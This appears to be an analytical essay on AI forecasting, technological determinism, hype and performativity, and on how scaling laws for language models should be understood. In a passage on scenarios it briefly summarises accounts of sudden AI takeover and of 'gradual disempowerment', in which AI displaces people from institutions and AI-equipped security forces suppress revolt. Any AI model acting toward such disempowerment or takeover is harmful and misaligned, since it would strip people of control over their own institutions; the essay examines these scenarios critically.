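# Technological determinism, hype and performativity in AI forecasts

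## AI forecasts and the scholars who criticise them

An AI forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do, how much money and computing power will go into them, or how they will affect society. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The audience for these forecasts now includes governments. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) told readers of Nextgov, a news site about US government technology, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

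Scholars criticise these forecasts, often for reasons other than error. They worry about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic while society mainly adapts, and about hype, the promotion of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. They also study performativity, or how a description or prediction can change what it describes.

### Four kinds of forecast

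The Forecasting Research Institute runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The two medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which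 the summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" does not convey. The institute writes for policymakers, but career advisers use such surveys too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts for readers who are choosing what to work on, and finds none especially reliable.

Trend extrapolation extends the past growth of a measured quantity into the future. A much-used series is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days over the longer run and about every 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had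 revised their estimates of the doubling time to four to four and a half months.

The same forecasters, who work at a small research group called the AI Futures Project, now prefer a different series, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They use it to forecast the arrival of the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in the update were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months from August 2026,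 which gives a date of spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the doubling time, and moves to late 2027 if that is three and a half months, the figure the group derived from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic.

A timeline model is more elaborate. It outputs a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability, and it can represent feedback, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a new observation to update their model's forecast in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The modellers worked out that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times, and kept only the simulated histories that matched it. In those histories, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was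 February 2027. A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Also requiring the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May made the median date later. The modellers all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much, and they use the result to argue for a pause.

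Scenarios present forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it develops superhuman AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, which can come earlier than their median forecast. Such a scenario can be checked by seeing whether events roughly follow it and estimating how fast they are moving in comparison. In August 2026 its authors estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also recorded misses. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as they knew this had not happened. Other scenario writers produce several futures. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels,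 began from 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI, following the practice of climate researchers and of the oil company Shell.

### Science and technology studies

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Its researchers ask who makes a prediction, with what instruments and assumptions, and who gains if others believe it. In *Introduction*, which opens the collection *Predictions*, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso describe predicting as an act that reveals the predictor's own "drives, beliefs, ideologies and biases". Not all of the field is hostile to prediction, however, and the three also treat it as a valuable and often successful part of the natural sciences and invite social scientists to attempt more of it.

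The branch of STS closest to this subject is the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about future technology affect what people do now. Suppose the head of a laboratory announces that AGI is five years away. Engineers apply for jobs there, investors call, and a minister asks for a briefing, long before anybody can know whether the date was right. Sociologists of expectations treat the announcement as an act in the present and try to explain the responses to it. As *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises the idea, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep.

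### Four claims in one critique

Criticism of AI forecasts usually arrives as a single complaint. It contains four claims, which need different evidence:

- Inevitability: forecasts present one trajectory as the only one available.
- Hidden choices: forecasts obscure the political and commercial decisions on which the outcome depends.
- Mobilisation: forecasts draw capital and attention to AI.
- Causation: forecasts help to bring about what they predict.

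Much of the evidence for the inevitability claim comes from policy papers and technologists' statements rather than from forecasts in the narrow sense. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reports a study in which Bareis and Katzenbach read AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four portrayed AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find similar language among technologists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has called the fusion of human and machine intelligence our "destiny", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the coming future as "unstoppable". A survey that spreads half its probability between 2039 and 2065 expresses more uncertainty than these statements do.

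Fisher and Severini argue that surveys may make an existing belief in AGI look like a credible forecast, because people who agree to estimate when AGI will arrive probably already took the idea seriously. They cite the polling that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014), for which the pollsters had drawn about 68% of respondents from conferences they ran themselves. The objection is fair to that poll but weaker against later ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, tested for this kind of bias, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

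Hidden choices are easier to find in real forecasts because they tend to be in the conditions. Sandkühler and colleagues reported some of their results with the proviso "if science continues undisrupted". The AI Futures Project's November update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development appears only in the text. Anyone who reads only the title will miss that the outcome depends on a decision. It would still be unfair to accuse the AI Futures Project of concealment, since it states the condition near the top and then urges governments and companies to slow development deliberately.

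Forecasts can also include political choices openly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks panellists when a major government will restrict the release of a model. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster counts regulation among the things that will slow adoption. Both treat political choices as events to predict, but a critic may reasonably say that a legislator needs to know what would follow from each law that could pass. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related argument that people's responses to AI depend on how they interpret it, which technologically deterministic scenarios leave out.

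Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the promise of AGI keeps attracting investment because it is vague and distant. He calls this "deep hype", a promise of civilisational change set too far in the future for anyone to test now. He points out that doubts about whether AGI is feasible did not stop OpenAI from raising the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up. The timing alone does not show how much of the investment was due to the promise of AGI and how much to the company's products. The evidence that AI forecasts mobilise attention is clearer. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement by prominent researchers and executives warning that AI could cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed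 steps towards global governance of AI and cited the warning as a reason.

The claim that forecasts help cause what they predict requires the most evidence. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Competitors who think AGI is coming, and that the first to build it will gain a decisive advantage, have a reason to hurry. The standard precedent is Moore's law, the 1965 prediction of steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Chip makers used it to guide investment, so the sociologists van Lente and Rip called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, while insisting that it was the firms' actions that fulfilled it. Hogan and colleagues warn researchers in their own field to investigate whether and how a prediction has such effects rather than assume that it does.

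Each of these claims can be true of a forecast when the others are false. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. He offered this as a law, and no industry organised itself around it. If he had also gone through every policy that might change the trend and argued that each would fail, he would have asserted inevitability without hiding any choices. An obscure survey can hide a choice without asserting inevitability, by reporting a wide spread of dates in answer to a question whose wording assumes a decision about regulation. A start-up might tell investors that it has a one-in-ten chance of success, list the laws this depends on, raise a billion dollars and fail. Its forecast would have mobilised investors without asserting inevitability, hiding choices or helping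 to bring about what it predicted. A forecast can also affect the outcome without publicity or new money. For example, a confidential memo that gives a rival country a 30% chance of developing AGI by 2030, and sets out the options for responding, could persuade a government to drop safety tests at its own laboratory and so bring AGI forward.

### Effects and accuracy

None of the four claims, even if true, shows that a forecast is wrong. If the causation claim holds, forecasts will be more accurate than they would otherwise have been, as Moore's law was. For example, an investor can read a forecast and pay for the data centre it depends on, which helps it come true. The inevitability claim comes closest to identifying an error, since a person who calls an event certain when its chance was 70% has overstated its probability, but the event may still happen on the predicted date.

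Critics often also say that forecasts are inaccurate, and that claim needs its own evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as lacking "clear definition or technical feasibility", a judgement about engineering that no study of investors could establish. The word "hype" encourages critics to mix claims about a forecast's effects with claims about its accuracy, because it refers both to raised expectations and to a lack of evidence.

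In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), by contrast, disputes only the accuracy of the November forecast. He argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are not evidence about whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. The argument does not consider whether the forecast frightens ministers or excites investors.

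Past forecasts can also be checked for accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Todd compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most had been too slow. He had himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd judged company leaders, whom critics most often accuse of hype, to have been only a little too optimistic.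 This record is strong evidence against the view that AI forecasts in general have been inflated, but it doesn't show whether they obscured choices, influenced investment or hastened the progress they predicted.

### The forecasters' defence

Forecasters answer that nobody can avoid taking a view of the future. A ministry that plans electricity supply for 2035 has assumed something about data centres, and a government that passes no law on advanced AI has assumed that it can wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced LEAP, starts from the observation that policymakers already consult experts routinely. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* presents a survey on what AI can do and how urgent it is. Since policymakers make assumptions about AI anyway, forecasters argue, it is better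 to write them down with a number and a date so that others can challenge them. Probabilities can be checked, unlike the claim that "AI will soon change everything", because over many questions, events to which a forecaster gave 80% should happen about 80% of the time.

Forecasters and their readers do check the forecasts. In the spring of 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. A new model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Lifland and colleagues disclosed in November that even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up they now inferred. Readers also noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed a question asking panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement,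 and the institute corrected the report.

This is a strong reply on accuracy, at least for near-term forecasts. It is weaker for distant dates, where Belsunces Gonçalves's complaint holds. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 today, though its author's record on shorter-term questions gives some guidance. The reply is also weaker for conditional forecasts. If governments slow AI development, the November forecast for 2027 will lapse without having been right or wrong. Even an accurate forecast may have attracted the investment that made it come true.

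## What technological determinism claims, and whether AI forecasters hold it

Few people call themselves technological determinists. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that scholars in his doctoral department dismissed determinism as a straw man. But the term covers several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

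### Versions of determinism

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) divided technological determinism into two claims. The first is that technology develops in a fixed sequence, so no society reaches the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. The second is that technology imposes a pattern of social relations. The hand mill needed craftsmen who could work at home and choose their hours, while the steam mill needed operatives who came to a factory and kept to its timetable. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is about how technology develops, and a forecast that AGI will end paid work is about its effect on society, so someone can accept either without the other.

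Heilbroner gave three pieces of evidence for a fixed sequence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps from what came before, and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will do decades ahead. He attributed the pattern to two constraints, knowledge and industrial skill. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, understood steam but struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. Heilbroner thought this evidence made his hypothesis plausible but did not prove it.

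Heilbroner also thought society had a good deal of influence on technology. Manufacturers in France and England tried interchangeable parts, but the system became established in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He recommended a "soft determinism" about the machine's influence on social relations. He thought determinism was mainly a problem of one historical period, in which markets had released technical change but the public means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On this view, better institutions for controlling technology would make determinism less true.

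In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of the term:

- Nomological: given the past and the laws of nature, only one future is possible, and technology drives society towards it.
- Normative: people have come to treat efficiency and productivity as goals that need no further defence, so technology escapes political and ethical judgement.
- Unintended consequences: even careful people cannot foresee what a technology will do, so they do not control the result.

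Bimber argued that only the nomological sense should be called technological determinism. The normative sense describes people's values, which could change, and the third describes a future that nobody can predict.

In 2008, the STS scholar Sally Wyatt distinguished four types of technological determinism by how people use the idea. In the justificatory use, a manager says that automation leaves the firm no choice but to dismiss staff. In the descriptive use, scholars identify determinism in other people's accounts, usually before rejecting it. Methodological determinism is a research strategy that starts with the technologies available to a society and uses them to study the society more broadly. In Wyatt's normative sense, which is close to Bimber's, technology has grown so large and complex that it is no longer under political control.

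An AI forecast can be deterministic in several of these senses. A forecast that AGI will arrive whatever anyone decides is nomological. An extrapolation of METR's time horizon is deterministic only in method, because it starts from a measured capability and leaves out politics. Leaving out politics is reasonable while the conditions behind the trend persist. A forecast that counts only productivity gains reflects the values described by Bimber's normative sense. The justificatory use depends on the reader, since a minister can cite even a cautious survey as proof that regulation is pointless. That use worries STS scholars most, and Dotson (2015) describes the "antidemocratic slant" of determinism as well recognised in the field.

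### Dafoe's mechanism

In 2015 Dafoe defended a limited determinism, starting from a disagreement between researchers who work at different scales. Those who study how engineers designed a particular bicycle or aeroplane find rival visions, accidents and choices, while those who study centuries find steady patterns, such as rising energy use and faster transport. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon, while colleagues who study how wind and thrown stones disturb the water object that nobody has seen the moon touch it.

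Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition causes this pattern. Each group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, its rivals must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Eventually, most surviving societies use the technology, whether or not their members wanted it. Dafoe answers the old argument against determinism, that technology only opens a door, by saying that competition "forces us through". People also anticipate this pressure, so a government may adopt a weapon long before any rival attacks.

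Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the government under the Tokugawa shoguns brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and the country largely did without firearms for some 200 years. Historians dispute how complete this disarmament was. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Japan had been able to choose to do without guns only while stronger countries left it alone.

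The mechanism therefore works best over long periods, among rivals who can reach one another, and for technologies that confer a large advantage. It explains why societies adopt a technology that meets a need, but explains little about the details of its design. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that states adopt technology faster when international competition exposes them to attack or coercion. Their argument is about adopting technology, most of which states get from abroad, and does not show that anyone had to invent it.

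Dafoe has answered the complaint that talk of AGI deprives citizens of agency. He says people who want to change history should not work from "a naive model of what's possible", because they will waste their effort where competitors push back. I think critics could welcome the stronger implication of his account, which is that competition is itself a social arrangement, and that rivals who can verify and enforce an agreement face less pressure to adopt a technology.

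### The Mechanize essay

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* (2025) goes much further. The founders of this start-up, which aims to automate the whole economy, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley: people can put up barriers, but these only delay its arrival. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". The argument has four premises:

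1. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it, and often several people do so independently.
2. Societies that have had no contact converge on the same technologies, so there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
3. Restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that assists them.

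Mechanize concludes that full automation is inevitable and that its founders can only choose whether to speed it up or wait for someone else to do so.

To support the first premise, Mechanize estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and notes that OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accepts that people often invent things simultaneously, but points out that prerequisites determine what people can build, not which of those things they build first. People can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows, so software for defending computers need not come after software for attacking them. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* maps more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections between them. So few connections would allow a vast number of possible orders if the map were complete, but many are still missing. Dafoe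 is closer to Mechanize. He argues that people could not discover some ideas about neural networks until computing was cheap, and that once any doctoral student could afford it, someone was very likely to discover them. His argument supports predicting the period in which an invention will appear, though that period may last years.

As evidence for convergence, Mechanize notes that when the Spanish arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a bureaucracy, despite having developed separately for over 10,000 years. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. Drago adds that Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Such cases refute a strict law of convergence. They are weaker evidence against Mechanize's looser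 claim, which uses the word "roughly" three times in one sentence and never makes it precise.

The third premise matters most for AI. Mechanize dismisses the restraint of nuclear power as evidence because coal, gas and hydroelectricity can do the same job, and proposes nuclear weapons as the true test. Drago objects that this narrows the thesis from technology in general to technologies with a decisive advantage, and makes it impossible to refute, because Mechanize can always say that a technology a society gave up had no decisive advantage. Drago also offers solar and wind power as a counterexample, since governments subsidised them for years before they could compete with fossil fuels. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that humanity may become better at acting together, so its past failures of restraint need not continue.

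Drago disputes the fourth premise by predicting a large market for tools that keep people employable, because workers threatened by automation will pay for them. Such tools may well delay full automation, but the prediction does not show that a person using one will remain cheaper or better than a machine working alone. Drago claims only that people can stay competitive "for a long time".

Drago also asks why a company that thinks automation inevitable needs to recruit anyone. Mechanize says people can change the timing, which would explain the recruiting but weakens its moral conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, observes that the United States, Canada and India were all bound to leave the British Empire, but that Canada left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Likewise,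 even if automation is inevitable, faster automation gives society less time to prepare, and those who speed it up are responsible for that.

### Technologies that people slowed or stopped

Nuclear power, human cloning and supersonic airliners are familiar examples of restraint. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, and nuclear power now supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity. France had access to much the same technology but chose to build a large fleet of reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, and it now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. National policy made a great difference to how much nuclear power each country used, but neither fell far behind the other as a result. This fits Mechanize's exemption for technologies with good substitutes.

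The absence of human cloning is harder to explain by the availability of substitutes. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many governments have banned reproductive cloning of people, and there is no verified case of a cloned baby. But a country that cloned people anyway would gain little, because the clones would take some twenty years to grow up and would have no obvious advantage over anybody else.

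Supersonic airliners support the premise of simultaneous invention, because the Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and the Anglo-French Concorde in March 1969. But regulation and the market both held the technology back. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Concorde had a unique capability, crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but it burned so much fuel that few travellers would pay the fare. It left service in 2003 and was never replaced. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, so supersonic travel may turn out to have been delayed by half a century rather than stopped.

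None of the three offered the quick, overwhelming advantage that Mechanize has in mind, so they cannot refute its third premise. Nuclear weapons did, and the record of restraint with them is mixed. Restraint did not prevent their development, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. Alliances partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, as one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism, since Germany and Japan have relied on American protection. These cases therefore provide a close precedent for limiting who has a dangerous technology, and how soon, but not for a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI.

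### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini ask what people must believe about history to expect AGI. They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics also try to predict technology over the long run but use different models, while strong skeptics think such predictions are meaningless or should be replaced by shorter-term ones.

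Much of the strong position comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author and computer scientist. In 1993 he argued that accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" and the desire for competitive advantage would together carry technology beyond human control. The desire for competitive advantage is close to Dafoe's mechanism. Bostrom took the weaker position in 2009, arguing that the outcome depends on whether technological trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible.

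According to Fisher and Severini, the camps are divided by three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. In their account, progress accelerates if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster. For the pessimistic side, they cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They also criticise skeptical modellers. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

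Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a hard case to make, because they need a favourable answer to every question. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, who extended his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang. It applies less well to recent AI forecasts. The LEAP survey defined AGI by performance and cost, so its panellists did not have to decide whether a machine can truly think. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder required a little over four more doublings, but no view about the whole history of technology. Progress can also stay steady while research productivity falls, if the amount of research grows fast enough. Evidence can help to show whether AI can supply the extra research.

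### Scenarios without opposition

A forecast can also be deterministic because of what its writer leaves out. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička examines two accounts of gradual catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that accumulate until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Both accounts cover society in far more depth than older stories of a sudden AI takeover do.

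Jedlička objects that nobody in either scenario fights back effectively. Both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He also expects negative feedback, meaning responses that slow the process down, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI use. He imagines future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and groups that AI has pushed out of work. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

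The historical cases support Jedlička's objection less than they first seem to. The machine-breakers lost, as Dafoe's mechanism would suggest. The writers had power because studios needed their labour, but in the gradual disempowerment scenario employers no longer need human workers. Kulveit and his colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The lack of effective opposition in the late stages of their scenario therefore follows from their argument. Jedlička's objection is much stronger for the early years, when people can still strike and governments still need their votes.

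Jedlička calls his alternative the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a threshold such as the arrival of AGI or an intelligence explosion. A social singularity is a break in how society behaves, which people bring about because they expect that threshold. It can therefore come before the technological singularity, and might even prevent it. The response must be strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, so ordinary protest or regulatory delay does not qualify. The concept usefully separates two events that many scenarios treat as one, but Jedlička gives no measure for deciding when a social singularity has occurred, and he accepts that its timing is hard to predict.

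### "Will", "will unless" and "60%"

Whether a forecast is deterministic depends on how far the forecaster thinks people's choices affect the outcome, and the forecast's wording is a poor guide to this. Let *a* be a course of action open to companies, governments and citizens, and let P(X | *a*) be the probability of X if they take it. A strong determinist about X holds that P(X | *a*) is 1 for every available *a*, while a more moderate determinist holds that it hardly changes from one *a* to another.

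"X will happen" can express either determinism or a prediction about what people will choose. Someone who says that Parliament will pass a budget still thinks its members have a say. Mechanize's forecast is deterministic because it rests on the claim that people's choices make no difference to the outcome.

A forecast of the form "X will happen unless people act" is not deterministic about X, because it implies that action would make X less likely. The AI Futures Project's November forecast has this form. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* uses a broader definition, "if x, then y", under which even this forecast is deterministic about what follows if nobody intervenes. The word "unless" can also mislead, by suggesting that AI development happens on its own and that people make a decision only when they stop it. "If companies keep expanding their research, X will happen" makes the same prediction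 and makes clear that the companies are already acting.

"X has a 60% chance" may not be the least deterministic of the three, although it sounds that way. Suppose one forecaster thinks that AGI by 2035 depends on an unsolved engineering problem, and gives it a 60% chance whatever governments do. Another thinks that AGI by then is certain without a treaty and impossible with one, and gives the treaty a 40% chance, so the chance of AGI is also 60% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0). Both are uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2035, but only the second thinks that it depends on a political choice.

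Fisher and Severini distinguish strong from weak transformationalists by how certain they are, so both forecasters would count as weak, however much influence each thinks society has. The LEAP experts' probabilities for AGI also measure only certainty, so they do not show whether the experts are determinists. Some may have allowed for the chance of a worldwide ban, and others may think that no ban could last.

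## Why "scaling law" is a disputed name

Many forecasts of AI progress rest on scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a model will perform if a developer trains it with a given amount of data and computation. The formulas do not predict whether any developer will pay to do so, but to a critic of determinism, the word "law" sounds like a claim that progress will come whatever people decide.

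### What the formulas state

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, mostly at OpenAI. They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of text, and compute, the amount of computation used in training. For a developer who divides a compute budget *C* in the best way between model size and data, the formula is

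L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

The pattern held across a hundred-million-fold range of compute, and changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few per cent. But Kaplan and colleagues expected the compute formula to fail eventually. Their recipe for efficient training used only a little more data as compute grew, so the formula would at some point predict a lower loss than that much data could support. They put this point at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10²³ operations, and warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher, a model that DeepMind described in 2021, used about two-thirds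 of that amount.

DeepMind researchers soon revised Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model and normally shrinks during training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, however much text it covered. This made short runs perform worse than they could have and biased the estimate towards larger models.

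Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, 70 billion against 280 billion, but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. They also fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

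Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The 2020 formula has no such minimum, so the 11% fall in loss it predicts for each tenfold increase cannot continue indefinitely.

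*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla result from partly reconstructed data, found that the published confidence intervals for the fitted formula were far too narrow, but its own fit still supported increasing model size and training text about equally. Many developers now deliberately depart from this recipe. A smaller model is cheaper to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out, so a developer who expects many users has a reason to train a small one for longer than the recipe advises. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

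Developers have also found other uses for compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Lu (2026) acknowledges in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that researchers have not agreed on a formula for these gains.

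### Three meanings of "law"

A law of nature holds whether or not anyone knows about it. An empirical regularity fits the cases people have measured but may fail beyond them. An industry target describes what companies intend to achieve and holds only while they keep working towards it.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of molecules and can therefore predict when it will fail, for example at very high pressure. Kaplan and colleagues hoped that someone would find a similar theory for language models but did not have one. Their formulas are therefore empirical regularities, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI’s Scale*, likewise calls them "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics". A regularity that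 has held over eight orders of magnitude is good evidence about the next tenfold increase but much weaker evidence about the next millionfold one.

The formulas also describe loss, which people often treat as a measure of intelligence or usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on tasks that matter, and noted that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, object that no single measure captures quality for everyone. A larger model reaches more communities, whose standards may conflict, so an average can improve while some people get worse results. Diaz and Madaio weaken their case by calling the gains from more data "superlinear", when Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns, but the objection does not depend on this.

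MacKenzie gives an example from Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher who works on Maltese. Much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation, and she told him that a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on a careful selection. The *D* in the formula counts tokens of a given kind of text, and adding worse text changes the curve.

### Loss against compute, and compute against time

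Two different curves are called scaling. The loss curve plots loss against compute, a technical relationship that engineers can measure by training a model and testing how well it predicts. The compute curve plots compute against time and mostly reflects decisions to spend money. According to figures MacKenzie cites from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

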